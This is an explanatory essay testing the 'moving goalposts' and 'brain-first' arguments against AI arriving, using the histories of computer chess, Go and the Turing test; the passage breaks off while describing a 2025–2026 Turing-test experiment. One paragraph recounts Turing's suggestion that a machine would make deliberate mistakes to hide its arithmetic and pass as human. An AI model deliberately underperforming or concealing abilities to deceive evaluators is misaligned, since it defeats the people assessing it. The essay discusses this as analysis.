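# Two arguments that artificial intelligence will not arrive in our lifetime: the moving goalposts and the need to understand the brain first

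## The two arguments and how to test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a branch of computer science and, in everyday speech, the machines its researchers are trying to build. John McCarthy (2007), the computer scientist who named the field, defined it as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". People have predicted when such machines will exist since the field's early years, and their predictions have a poor record. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Bertrand Meyer counted this among the field's worst over-promises in his 2011 obituary, *John McCarthy*. He also recalled that critics of AI had once thought it unthinkable for computers to beat chess champions routinely.

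Sceptics often give two arguments that nobody now alive will see artificial intelligence. The goalpost argument is that AI never arrives because people redefine "AI" each time a machine achieves it. The brain-first argument is that nobody can build intelligence until biologists have explained how the brain produces it, which they are far from doing. By early December 2026, leading companies had declared general intelligence achieved and many researchers disagreed, so the definition of arrival matters a good deal.

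Two terms narrower than "artificial intelligence" are widely used. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a machine with roughly human breadth of ability. Its exact definition is disputed, so a claim about AGI means little until the speaker says which definition they are using. *Human-level AI*, the term used in most forecasts, is a machine that does a given list of tasks at least as well as people do. Because the tasks are listed, claims about it are easier to check.

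### Premises and conclusions

The goalpost argument runs as follows.

1. Artificial intelligence arrives when a machine does something that people accept as requiring intelligence.
2. Whenever a machine does such a thing, people stop accepting that it requires intelligence.
3. People will go on reacting in this way, whatever machines come to do.
4. Therefore artificial intelligence will never arrive.

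The brain-first argument has a shorter form.

1. Nobody can build an intelligent machine without first understanding how biology produces intelligence.
2. Biologists will not reach that understanding within the lifetime of anyone now alive.
3. Therefore nobody now alive will see an intelligent machine.

Both arguments are logically valid, so any dispute must be about their premises. The goalpost argument doesn't depend on a date, so if it works at all, it works for the year 3000 as well as for 2050, and "not in our lifetime" understates its conclusion. The brain-first argument's time limit comes entirely from its premise about the pace of biology.

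Sceptics seldom state the premises in full. Roger Schank (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence*, looked back on his career in the field and wrote that a robot just like a person "will never appear in reality". The blog Afflictor praised the essay and added its own brain-first reason, that we cannot explain to computers how the human brain works because we do not yet know ourselves. The AI researcher Mark Humphrys and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made fuller forecasts of this kind.

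### Where the saying comes from

The goalpost argument has behind it a saying with many wordings, most of them jokes. Garson O'Toole's *Quote* (2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, lists fifteen dated versions. The earliest is from 1971, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie credited the American computer scientist Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a collective name for problems we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. Wikipedia's *AI effect* dates the remark to 1970 and its publication to 1971. In a 1979 book, the historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who answered every success, such as good play at checkers, by objecting that it was not thinking. In another book that year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the programmer Larry Tesler with the version that became best known: "AI is whatever hasn't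 been done yet."

Tesler's *CV*, a web page of career notes, dates the remark to about 1970 and words it differently, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version describes a research field whose contents change, while Tesler's describes people who define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe only humans have, and who must therefore find another name for whatever a machine can do. Tesler added that they treat animals in the same way. The tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it is now called the AI effect. The goalpost argument needs Tesler's wording, because solved problems can move from one field to neighbouring ones without anybody denying that they took intelligence to solve.

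Ten of O'Toole's fifteen entries date from 1982 to 1988, and six of those are anonymous, which suggests a joke in general circulation. The entries also rule out different things. "If it's useful, it isn't AI" dates from May 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" from that September, and "If it works, it isn't AI" from 1984. A program can be useful without anyone understanding it, and it can work without being useful. Only the versions about what works, or about what machines have already done, imply that AI will never arrive. Under the version about understanding, a machine that nobody fully understands still counts as AI.

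The wording people quote most today, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", is usually attributed to McCarthy. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find was in Meyer's obituary of McCarthy, from October 2011. Meyer had taken McCarthy's course at Stanford and reported hearing the remark from him in person. Three well-known books, by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, repeat the attribution, and all three cite a 2012 article by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. McCarthy probably did say it, based on the word of one good witness, but much the same joke had been in print, unattributed, since 1984.

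In a passage that Wikipedia quotes, McCorduck called this pattern an "odd paradox" in which programs that achieved intelligent behaviour soon became part of whatever field had a use for them, and AI researchers kept only the failures, "the tough nuts that couldn't yet be cracked". Symbolic mathematics, such as getting a computer to factor polynomials or to integrate and differentiate formulas, was an early goal of AI. O'Toole notes that after great progress it became a subfield of algorithm design. Meyer gives the example of garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs, which was once advanced AI and now keeps smartphones from freezing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *Artificial Intelligence*, adds planning and scheduling, since everyone relies on a phone to work out complicated routes but nobody thinks of the phone as a mind.

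Because of this paradox, anyone who judges AI by what is called AI at a given moment leaves out the field's successes. They would conclude in any decade that the field had solved nothing, however much its researchers had solved.

### If "AI" means whatever machines cannot yet do

In *The Current State Of AI* (1983), Schank traced the moving goalposts to the "technological answer" to what AI is, which defines it as getting a machine to do what previously only humans have done. Once a computer has done something, it is no longer uniquely human, and so it is no longer AI. In the 1991 essay *Where's the AI*, Schank called this the "gee whiz view", on which a task must be AI if no machine ever did it before. The essay's examples were chess programs and optical character readers, which turn printed text into computer text.

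The same ambiguity was there at the start, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955. The proposal set out to make machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". If "now" means 1955, the set of problems is fixed and machines can work through it. But if it means the time of reading, a problem leaves the set as soon as a machine can solve it, so the set never includes anything machines can do.

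To illustrate the effect, suppose that "AI" covers five tasks, which machines manage in this order: playing good checkers, integrating formulas, reading print, beating the world chess champion and planning a route across a city.

| Task a machine has just done | What "AI" covers if the definition retreats | Has AI arrived? | Score on the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Checkers, integration, print, chess, routes | No | 0 of 5 |
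| Checkers | Integration, print, chess, routes | No | 1 of 5 |
| Integration | Print, chess, routes | No | 2 of 5 |
| Print | Chess, routes | No | 3 of 5 |
| Chess | Routes | No | 4 of 5 |
| Routes | Nothing | The question has no subject | 5 of 5 |

As long as one task remains, "AI has not arrived" is true by definition. A reader who saw only the column of noes could not tell whether machines do none of the five tasks or four of them. The score in the last column does show the difference, because it is counted against the original list. Real lists also never end, since people can always think of another task, so the sentence can never become false and tells readers nothing about machines.

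A defender of the goalpost argument could make the more modest prediction that people will refuse to call machines "AI" whatever they do. Evidence could count against this prediction, and some already does. O'Toole remarked in 2024 that the attitude behind the saying may be obsolete, and companies now put "AI" on products because they work. Even if the prediction came true, machines might still do everything that people do, with all the consequences for work and science. People who ask whether AI will come in their lifetime are usually asking about those abilities and consequences, and rarely about what the machines will be called.

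### The complaint about moving goalposts

Defenders of AI use the same history for the opposite purpose. They complain that sceptics set a standard, and when a machine met it, set another instead of conceding. Meyer, for example, cites McCarthy's remark to explain why a field with astounding results had a bad name. People who make the goalpost argument infer that because the standard has always changed, it always will, and so AI will never come.

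Each past change in the standard for AI was either justified or unjustified. If it was unjustified, the machine that met the old standard was artificially intelligent by the standard its critics had set, and AI has already arrived. If it was justified, the old standard must have been a bad one, but a run of bad standards gives no reason to think that a good one is impossible or that machines could never meet it. In either case, the history can show whether particular people changed their minds for good reasons, but not that AI will never arrive.

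### When a change of criterion is legitimate

According to an essay in Invention & Technology, we can build smart machines without defining intelligence, just as we can build a watch without defining time. This is sound advice for builders, but anyone who wants to know whether a machine is intelligent needs some criterion. They nearly always have to settle for a *proxy*, a measurable task that stands in for something harder to measure, such as intelligence. In current research the proxy is often a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

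A proxy fails when someone can do well on it without having the ability it is meant to measure. If a student gets full marks in a chemistry examination by memorising a stolen answer key, the teacher is right to set a different paper. A machine can also do well on a proxy without having the ability, even when nobody has cheated, because people chose the proxy by looking at other people. Someone who plays superb chess generally has many other abilities as well, so it was easy to suppose that a machine would need them too. Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's 1979 guess that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and could get bored with chess and ask to discuss poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could not discuss anything, which removed Hofstadter's reason for treating chess as a sign of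 general intelligence.

A change of criterion is legitimate when the person making it can say, without mentioning machines, what ability the old criterion stood for, and can produce evidence that the machine lacks that ability. Such evidence might be failure at similar tasks that anyone with the ability would manage. A change is evasion when the only reason for it is that a machine has now done the task. Tesler believed that this was the usual motive, and McCorduck agreed, writing that the central issue is "the social, not scientific, definition" of thinking and that a generation of intellectuals had taken its identity from its intelligence. They may well have been right about many critics, but a critic with a bad motive can still have a good reason, and the test applies only to the reason.

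People often stop counting a machine's ability as intelligence because they understand how it works, but that reason is not enough by itself. If it were, a complete explanation of the brain would mean that nobody had ever been intelligent. The problem is worse for someone who also accepts the brain-first argument. If they believe that we must understand intelligence before we can build it, and that nothing we understand is intelligence, they have ruled out artificial intelligence without examining any machine.

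Some sceptics have never moved the goalposts. An essayist in The American Scholar starts from the old observation that a computer can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. On this view, computers will keep producing feats that look like thought, since we keep learning how to order new ones, and critics can consistently go on denying that computers think. The denial isn't evasive, because the essayist never said that performing a particular task would be enough to show thought. But no performance could count against the view, so it doesn't predict what machines will be unable to do.

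### How much biology the brain-first argument needs

The claim that AI depends on understanding the brain comes in three strengths, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

On the *strong version*, biologists must explain in detail how the brain produces intelligence before anyone can build a machine that has it. On the *middle version*, engineers can do without the details, but they need certain principles that only the study of living things will supply. On the *weak version*, biology is one useful source of ideas among others. Schank took a position close to the weak version in 1983, writing that linking AI to research on brains, eyes and ears "can be quite significant". Schank also expected AI to help those fields in return, because their specialists often did not understand the function of the parts they studied.

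Only the strong version supports "not in our lifetime" on its own. The middle version supports it if an essential principle is still missing and will stay missing for decades, and a sceptic would have to name that principle to show this. The weak version doesn't bear on when AI will arrive. Evidence that AI researchers once borrowed an idea from neuroscience therefore doesn't support the strong version, although sceptics sometimes present it as if it did.

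The strong version can follow from how AI is defined. Schank also described a scientific definition, in which the aim of AI is to find out how people think, in a form that can run on a computer. Under that definition, building AI and explaining human thought are the same job, so nobody can finish one without the other. McCarthy kept them separate, describing AI as related to the similar task of using computers to understand human intelligence.

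The other reason for the strong version is an assumption about programming, visible in the blog's phrase about explaining the brain to computers. If a programmer has to write down every step, a machine can do only what some person already knows how to spell out. Much of current AI does not work like that. A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units, and *training* automatically adjusts the strengths of the connections, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. The engineers have to know how to run the training but not how to do the task, and often they cannot say afterwards how the network does it. This removes one reason for the strong version without refuting it, since training might still fall short of intelligence because it lacks something we could learn only by studying brains.

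Doubts about whether brain science could supply such instructions date back to the first computers. In *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the notes of a 1949 discussion at Manchester, one speaker complained that neurophysiology was not progressing and that no one knew just what to measure. The same speaker pointed out that physiologists start with a system they did not make, while the builders of a "mechanical brain" start with one they did, and asked whether the two approaches were really the same. The strong version of the argument depends on the two being the same, or nearly so.

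### Questions for each case

A historical case counts for or against the goalpost argument only once four questions have answers.

1. Who set the mark? A newspaper's enthusiasm does not bind a sceptic who never shared it.
2. Did that person call the mark sufficient for intelligence, or only necessary, or merely interesting? Symbolic integration was a goal of early AI, and having a goal is different from promising to concede once somebody reaches it.
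3. What did the same person say after a machine met the mark, and did the reason given pass the test for a legitimate change?
4. Have machines since met the replacement too? If they have, it matters whether the person conceded or moved again.

The brain-first argument calls for two questions, and both need dates.

1. What biological knowledge did the sceptic call necessary, and for building what? "Understanding the brain" is too loose to check, while a full account of how neurons store memories would do. The sceptic must also say what the machine would be able to do, because otherwise any machine that appears too early can be dismissed as not really intelligent, and the dispute is back at the goalposts.
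2. Did anyone build the thing without that knowledge? The comparison is with what biologists knew when the machine first worked. If the builders used some biology but less than the sceptic required, the strong version fails for that case and the middle version may survive.

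## Chess and Go: what was said before and after the machines won

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Eight years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the prediction with some relish in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Simon had also said in the same talk that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, so that claim did not depend on a computer becoming chess champion. But in a 1958 paper he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

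Other researchers valued chess mainly as something to experiment on. McCarthy (1997) recalled in *AI as Sport* that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence in 1965. Geneticists breed *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, to learn about heredity in general. In Kronrod's view, chess mattered for what researchers would learn by programming it, and a champion machine that taught them nothing would be worth little.

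### Dreyfus, Papert and Hofstadter

In his report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus noted that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus's explanation was that a human player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, noticing for example that a rook is undefended, and only then "counts out" the possible moves. Programs could only count out, and the number of possibilities grows too fast for that. He classed chess and Go together as "uncomputable games" and made an argument close to the one that we must understand the brain first. Significant progress in this class, he wrote, would have to await a different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the little-understood human brain.

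The mathematician Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that there had been plenty of progress. He had arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. When a newsletter printed the game alongside the remark about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that the remark was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction. Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress, Dreyfus had misjudged what digital computers could do. If it did not count because it was no champion, then the limit Dreyfus claimed for machines lay above the level of most human players, and it was no reason to doubt that machines could reach ordinary human competence. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

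Hofstadter made the boldest claim about what winning would require. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. He included this among ten speculations, which he called personal opinions that might well change. His guess would be wrong if a machine that could only play chess became champion, whereas Simon's forecast could be wrong just by missing its date.

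### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM's Deep Blue searched a *game tree*, the set of positions that can follow from the one on the board. Each level of the tree is one move by one player, called a *ply*. Even a fast computer can't follow every branch to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores the position. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) gives the usual starting point: a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, with adjustments for where the pieces stand and how safe the king is.

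Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program searches no further. The scores below are in pawns, from White's side, so White wants a high score and Black a low one.

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −4 | not examined | not examined | −4 at best |
| C | +4 | +2 | +3 | +2 |

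Move A is worth +1, because Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. The program then looks at B and finds that Black's first reply leaves White four pawns down. The other two replies might win White a queen, but Black would not play them, so the program skips them and goes on to C, which it plays. Programmers call this shortcut *alpha-beta pruning*, and it never changes the final choice.

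A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, so a tree four plies deep ends in 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. With alpha-beta pruning, a program that always examined the best moves first would need to evaluate only 2 × 35² − 1 of them, or 2,449. In practice the order is never perfect, but good pruning nearly doubles the depth a computer can reach in a given time.

Deep Blue's design slides from Hot Chips, a processor conference, describe 30 linked computers, each with 16 chess chips, that together examined an average of 200 million positions a second. A commentary in the Washington Examiner put this at 36 billion positions in the three minutes available for a typical move, and concluded that such machines "simply calculate". That many positions would cover a chess tree to a depth of just under seven plies without pruning, or about thirteen with perfect pruning.

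"Brute force" fairly describes how Deep Blue examined far more positions than any person could, but it leaves out the evaluation function, the rules for judging those positions, which people had drawn from centuries of chess. According to the slides, the designers aimed to include every evaluation term from the chess books, as well as terms to cover the known weaknesses of computers, and chip speed was "secondary". The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full time with the team and played position after position against the machine.

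### The match and the reactions

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996, with three wins, two draws and a loss. He lost the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. The day after the rematch ended, the television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer reported that the scores had been level before the last game, which Kasparov resigned after about an hour. His adviser Frederic Friedel thought that the second game had decided the match. Kasparov could have drawn that game but resigned, assuming that a machine playing so well must have calculated everything.

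By then Hofstadter had changed his mind, persuaded by computers' gains over the previous decade. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story from February 1996, quotes him: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could play well without deep thinking. He had ranked chess with the creative arts in 1979, but now he put music and literature above it because, in his view, they needed a soul.

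Others quoted in the story had not changed their views. Simon admitted that he had expected selective search to succeed with much less raw calculation, but he still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." The philosopher John Searle replied that the machine's victory mattered no more than a pocket calculator's superiority at addition, since human intelligence requires consciousness. Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he had his first glimpse of artificial intelligence when Deep Blue offered him a pawn in the first game of the 1996 match.

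McCarthy was disappointed with computer chess. In *AI as Sport*, he wrote that it had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. Early programs, like people, discarded unpromising moves before examining them. Programmers largely gave this up around 1969, because the programs sometimes discarded good moves and computers had become fast enough to examine every move. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each more or less separately. McCarthy thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, but programs built on the existing principles could no longer search deeply. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computation, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

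McCarthy was clearly not defending human uniqueness, and his complaint predated Kasparov's defeat. He wrote in a draft (McCarthy, 1989) that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business.

On the *NewsHour*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said that this was the time for sceptics to start moving the goalposts. He gave his fellow guest Dreyfus as an example, saying that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had put up with that story for 35 years. He said that chess was a formal game, cut off from the rest of life, and that he had always accepted that a computer could in principle play it at championship level.

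The 1965 report partly supports Dreyfus. The sentence about amateur chess is about the programs of the day, and he listed chess among the formal activities, whose meaning doesn't depend on anything outside them. He thought everyday situations and natural language were harder, as he still did in 1997. But he had also said that significant progress in games like chess would need a new kind of computer, and Deep Blue was a digital computer whose engineers had not needed to understand the brain. His forecast was wrong, though he had not changed his criterion of intelligence.

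Dennett then challenged Dreyfus to name something a robot would never do. Dreyfus answered that a robot programmed with symbolic rules would not understand natural language. He made an exception for machines that simulate neurons, and said there was no reason those should not be intelligent.

### Was it fair to discount chess?

Critics objected to both Deep Blue's method and its range. The objection to its method, that it searched blindly and so could not be intelligent, is the weaker. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as a single neuron is not. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. The right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, and everybody calls it insight.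 If a computer made the same comparisons, its programmers could print them all out, and the process would look as blind as Deep Blue's search.

The objection to Deep Blue's narrow range is much better. It could not recognise a chess piece or pick one up. Things that are easy for people are often hard for machines, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Deep Blue also could not answer questions about chess. Writing between the two matches, Davis gave two examples, "What is checkmate?" and whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. A child can answer both after a few lessons. These failures show that Deep Blue lacked the general ability that the championship was supposed to indicate, and they would show the same about a person.

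So people were right to stop treating a chess championship as evidence of general intelligence. Hofstadter's remark went further. A machine had chosen excellent moves without broad understanding, but that doesn't mean choosing them takes no intelligence. McDermott called the machine "a little bit" intelligent, which seems about right.

Hofstadter's later comments suggest that he had always wanted something else from AI. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says that Deep Blue's success reveals nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. But in a later interview, quoted in the forum post *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said that the accelerating progress of AI had caught him off guard, and spoke of a sense of terror.

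### Why Go was harder

After Deep Blue's win, critics said chess had been relatively simple to crack and the true test was Go, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo had anticipated this in the Spokesman-Review story, where he asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit.

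In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In 1997 The New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, as saying that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game, "maybe even longer". He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. The newspaper, not Hut, told readers that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming as good as the real thing.

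Hut had good reasons for pessimism. A Go player has about 200 possible moves on average, so two moves by each player can lead to 1.6 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. The newspaper estimated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue, looking fourteen moves ahead, would need a year and a half to choose one move, even with pruning.

Faster hardware would not have solved the other problem, which was that nobody could write a good evaluation function. All the stones are alike, so counting them is little help in judging a position, and a single stone can let one player capture the other's large enclosure. Experts rely on patterns they find hard to describe. One of the best programs of the time, David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, contained about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, all entered by hand, and was still weak. Fotland said that a program would have to "play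 smart like a person". He predicted in The New York Times' *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) that writing a strong Go program would teach programmers more about human-like thinking than chess had.

Starting in 2006, programmers partly worked around the missing formula with *Monte Carlo tree search*. To judge a position, the program plays the game out from there many times with partly random moves and uses the proportion of wins as the score. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes a 2009 game on a small 9-by-9 board in which Fuego, programmed with little knowledge of Go beyond the rules, beat the professional Chun-Hsun Chou. On the full board, Crazy Stone, another leading program, still lost a five-game match to a strong amateur in 2014.

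### How AlphaGo combined learning with search

AlphaGo, from the London company Google DeepMind, kept the tree search and added neural networks. DeepMind's researchers first trained a *policy network* on about 30 million positions from online games between strong human players. The network assigned each possible move a probability, and its first choice matched the human player's move 57 per cent of the time. They then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, strengthening the tendencies that led to wins. Finally, they used positions from such games to train a *value network* to estimate who would win, which gave them the evaluation function that nobody had managed to write by hand.

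During a game, AlphaGo explored the tree thousands of times before each move. At every branching point, it followed the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus that favored probable moves with few visits. In simplified form, the bonus is P × √N ÷ (1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits so far to all the moves at that point, and n is the number of visits to this one.

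For example, after 100 visits to a position, move X might have an average result of 0.55, a probability of 0.3 and 60 visits. Its bonus is 0.3 × 10 ÷ 61, about 0.05, so its total is 0.60. Move Y has a lower average, 0.52, but a probability of 0.4 and 39 visits. Its bonus is 0.10 and its total is 0.62, so the search tries Y next. A move to which the policy network gave a probability of 0.001 would get almost no bonus, and the search would rarely try it. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout and used the combined value to update the averages for the moves that led there. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most.

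This closely matches the division of labour Dreyfus described in 1965, with the policy network zeroing in and the search counting out. He was right that Go required both, but wrong that digital computers could do only the counting out. The comparison doesn't settle how much research on real brains contributed to the networks.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one, less than nineteen years after Hut said it might take a hundred. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in the match against Fan than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, so it was not just Deep Blue on faster hardware.

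Lee said the contest had shown his own weaknesses "but not the weakness of humanity". The reporter who had quoted Hut in 1997 included the remark in a New York Times article originally headlined *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army*, which the Deccan Herald reprinted.

### AlphaZero and the next demands

In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, so any objection that AlphaGo had relied on human players no longer applied. DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero started from the rules and a network with random connection strengths, so its first games were nonsense. The network produced move probabilities and a forecast of the winner, which the program used to guide its search as it played against itself.

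The method works because searching ahead finds better moves than the network produces on its own. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network so that its probabilities came closer to the moves the search had selected, and its forecasts closer to the actual results. The improved network then made the search stronger in the next round of games. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

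AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional chess programs, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a three-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. McCarthy had said in 1997 that championship chess should be possible with far less computation. He was right about the number of positions, but AlphaZero did much more arithmetic on each one and needed a huge amount of computing to train.

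Critics now asked for other things. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues wanted programs that could learn a game from about as much experience as a person needs, and adapt to a new board or a changed rule without retraining from scratch. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in 2018 that AlphaZero had not learned from nothing, because its designers had built in tree search and the rules. DeepMind met part of that objection in 2019 with MuZero, which learned to predict the course of a game and could search ahead without consulting the rules. Lake's request was the more probing one, because it was for an ability that people plainly have and these programs lacked.

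In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a freely available Go program built along AlphaZero's lines and stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo did not react to the danger until it was too late, although amateurs could spot it and easily beat the attacking program. An American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and in 2023 won 14 games out of 15 against a top program without a computer's help during play. Go had seemed out of reach in 1997 partly because players must judge whether a group of stones is alive or dead, and KataGo, for all its strength, could not do this reliably.

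## The Turing test and the Winograd schemas

When Dennett asked Dreyfus in 1997 to name something a robot would never do, Dreyfus chose understanding natural language. Two well-known tests measure roughly that ability. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. The Winograd schemas are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Machines have passed both, and many people deny that this shows much. Whether those people are moving the goalposts depends on what critics said before the machines succeeded.

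### Turing's game and his two forecasts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought the question was too vague to discuss. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, he gave the woman's part to a man. Researchers today usually ask the interrogator to tell the human from the machine.

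Turing thought that playing the imitation game well was enough to show that a machine could think, but not that it was necessary. He admitted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it played badly. He called this a very strong objection, but said that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well.

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. Someone who guessed would be right half the time, so his prediction allowed for machines that people could still often detect in 2000. Other people later treated 70 per cent as a pass mark, though Turing never called it one.

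Turing's second forecast was that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This is the reverse of the AI effect, since Turing expected people to broaden the word "thinking" to cover machines as they improved. In 1996 Searle was still contradicting Simon on whether machines could be said to think.

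### "You will never be able to make one to do X"

Turing foresaw resistance. Under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities", he collected claims that machines may do everything mentioned so far but will never do some further thing, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. People seldom gave reasons for these claims, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which each had a narrow purpose and varied little in their behaviour. Those who make the goalpost argument generalise in a similar way, from how people have reacted to machines so far to how they always will.

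Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do X made little impression, because any method had to be mechanical and people would therefore think it "really rather base". This is the AI effect, which Turing described about twenty years before Tesler's remark. He also suggested a motive much like the one McCorduck later gave. People like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and intellectuals are especially attached to this belief because they value thinking so highly.

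Turing also considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its perfect arithmetic. He answered that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. But if a machine has to hide an ability in order to win, the game rewards likeness to people, which is not always the same as intelligence.

Turing's paper doesn't support the argument that we must understand the brain first. He wanted to allow machines whose builders couldn't satisfactorily describe how they worked because they had used largely experimental methods. He thought there was a mystery about consciousness, but didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

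### Programs that fooled people too easily

ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. Some users believed they were talking to a real psychiatrist. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) attributes this partly to how forgiving people are in conversation. The kind of therapist ELIZA imitated may say little except to encourage the patient to go on. The tendency to see human qualities in simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect.

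The Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing test, gave judges five minutes to decide whether they were talking to a person or a program. Levesque and colleagues noted that the transcripts contained puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts: "Everything, it would seem, except clear and direct answers to questions." Judges had to persist to get past the prepared small talk, and five minutes was too short for that. Levesque and colleagues also disliked the role of deception, since even a truly intelligent machine would have to invent a height and parents to pass as human.

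In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman fooled 30 per cent of judges into thinking it was human, according to the website Commonsense Reasoning, and some people declared that it had passed the Turing test. The other 70 per cent judged correctly, which matches the figure in Turing's forecast. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) cite Goostman as a clearly unintelligent program that people had declared a winner. The publicity helped interest researchers in alternatives, and they held a workshop called Beyond the Turing Test in 2015.

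### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The first programs to do well in a direct comparison with people were large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Jones and Bergen (2026) describe the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, having released the first results in 2025. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. To do well, the machine had to seem more human than the person, whereas in the simpler two-party test, where an interrogator talks to one witness at a time, it only has to be plausible.

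The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research volunteers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. This produced 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

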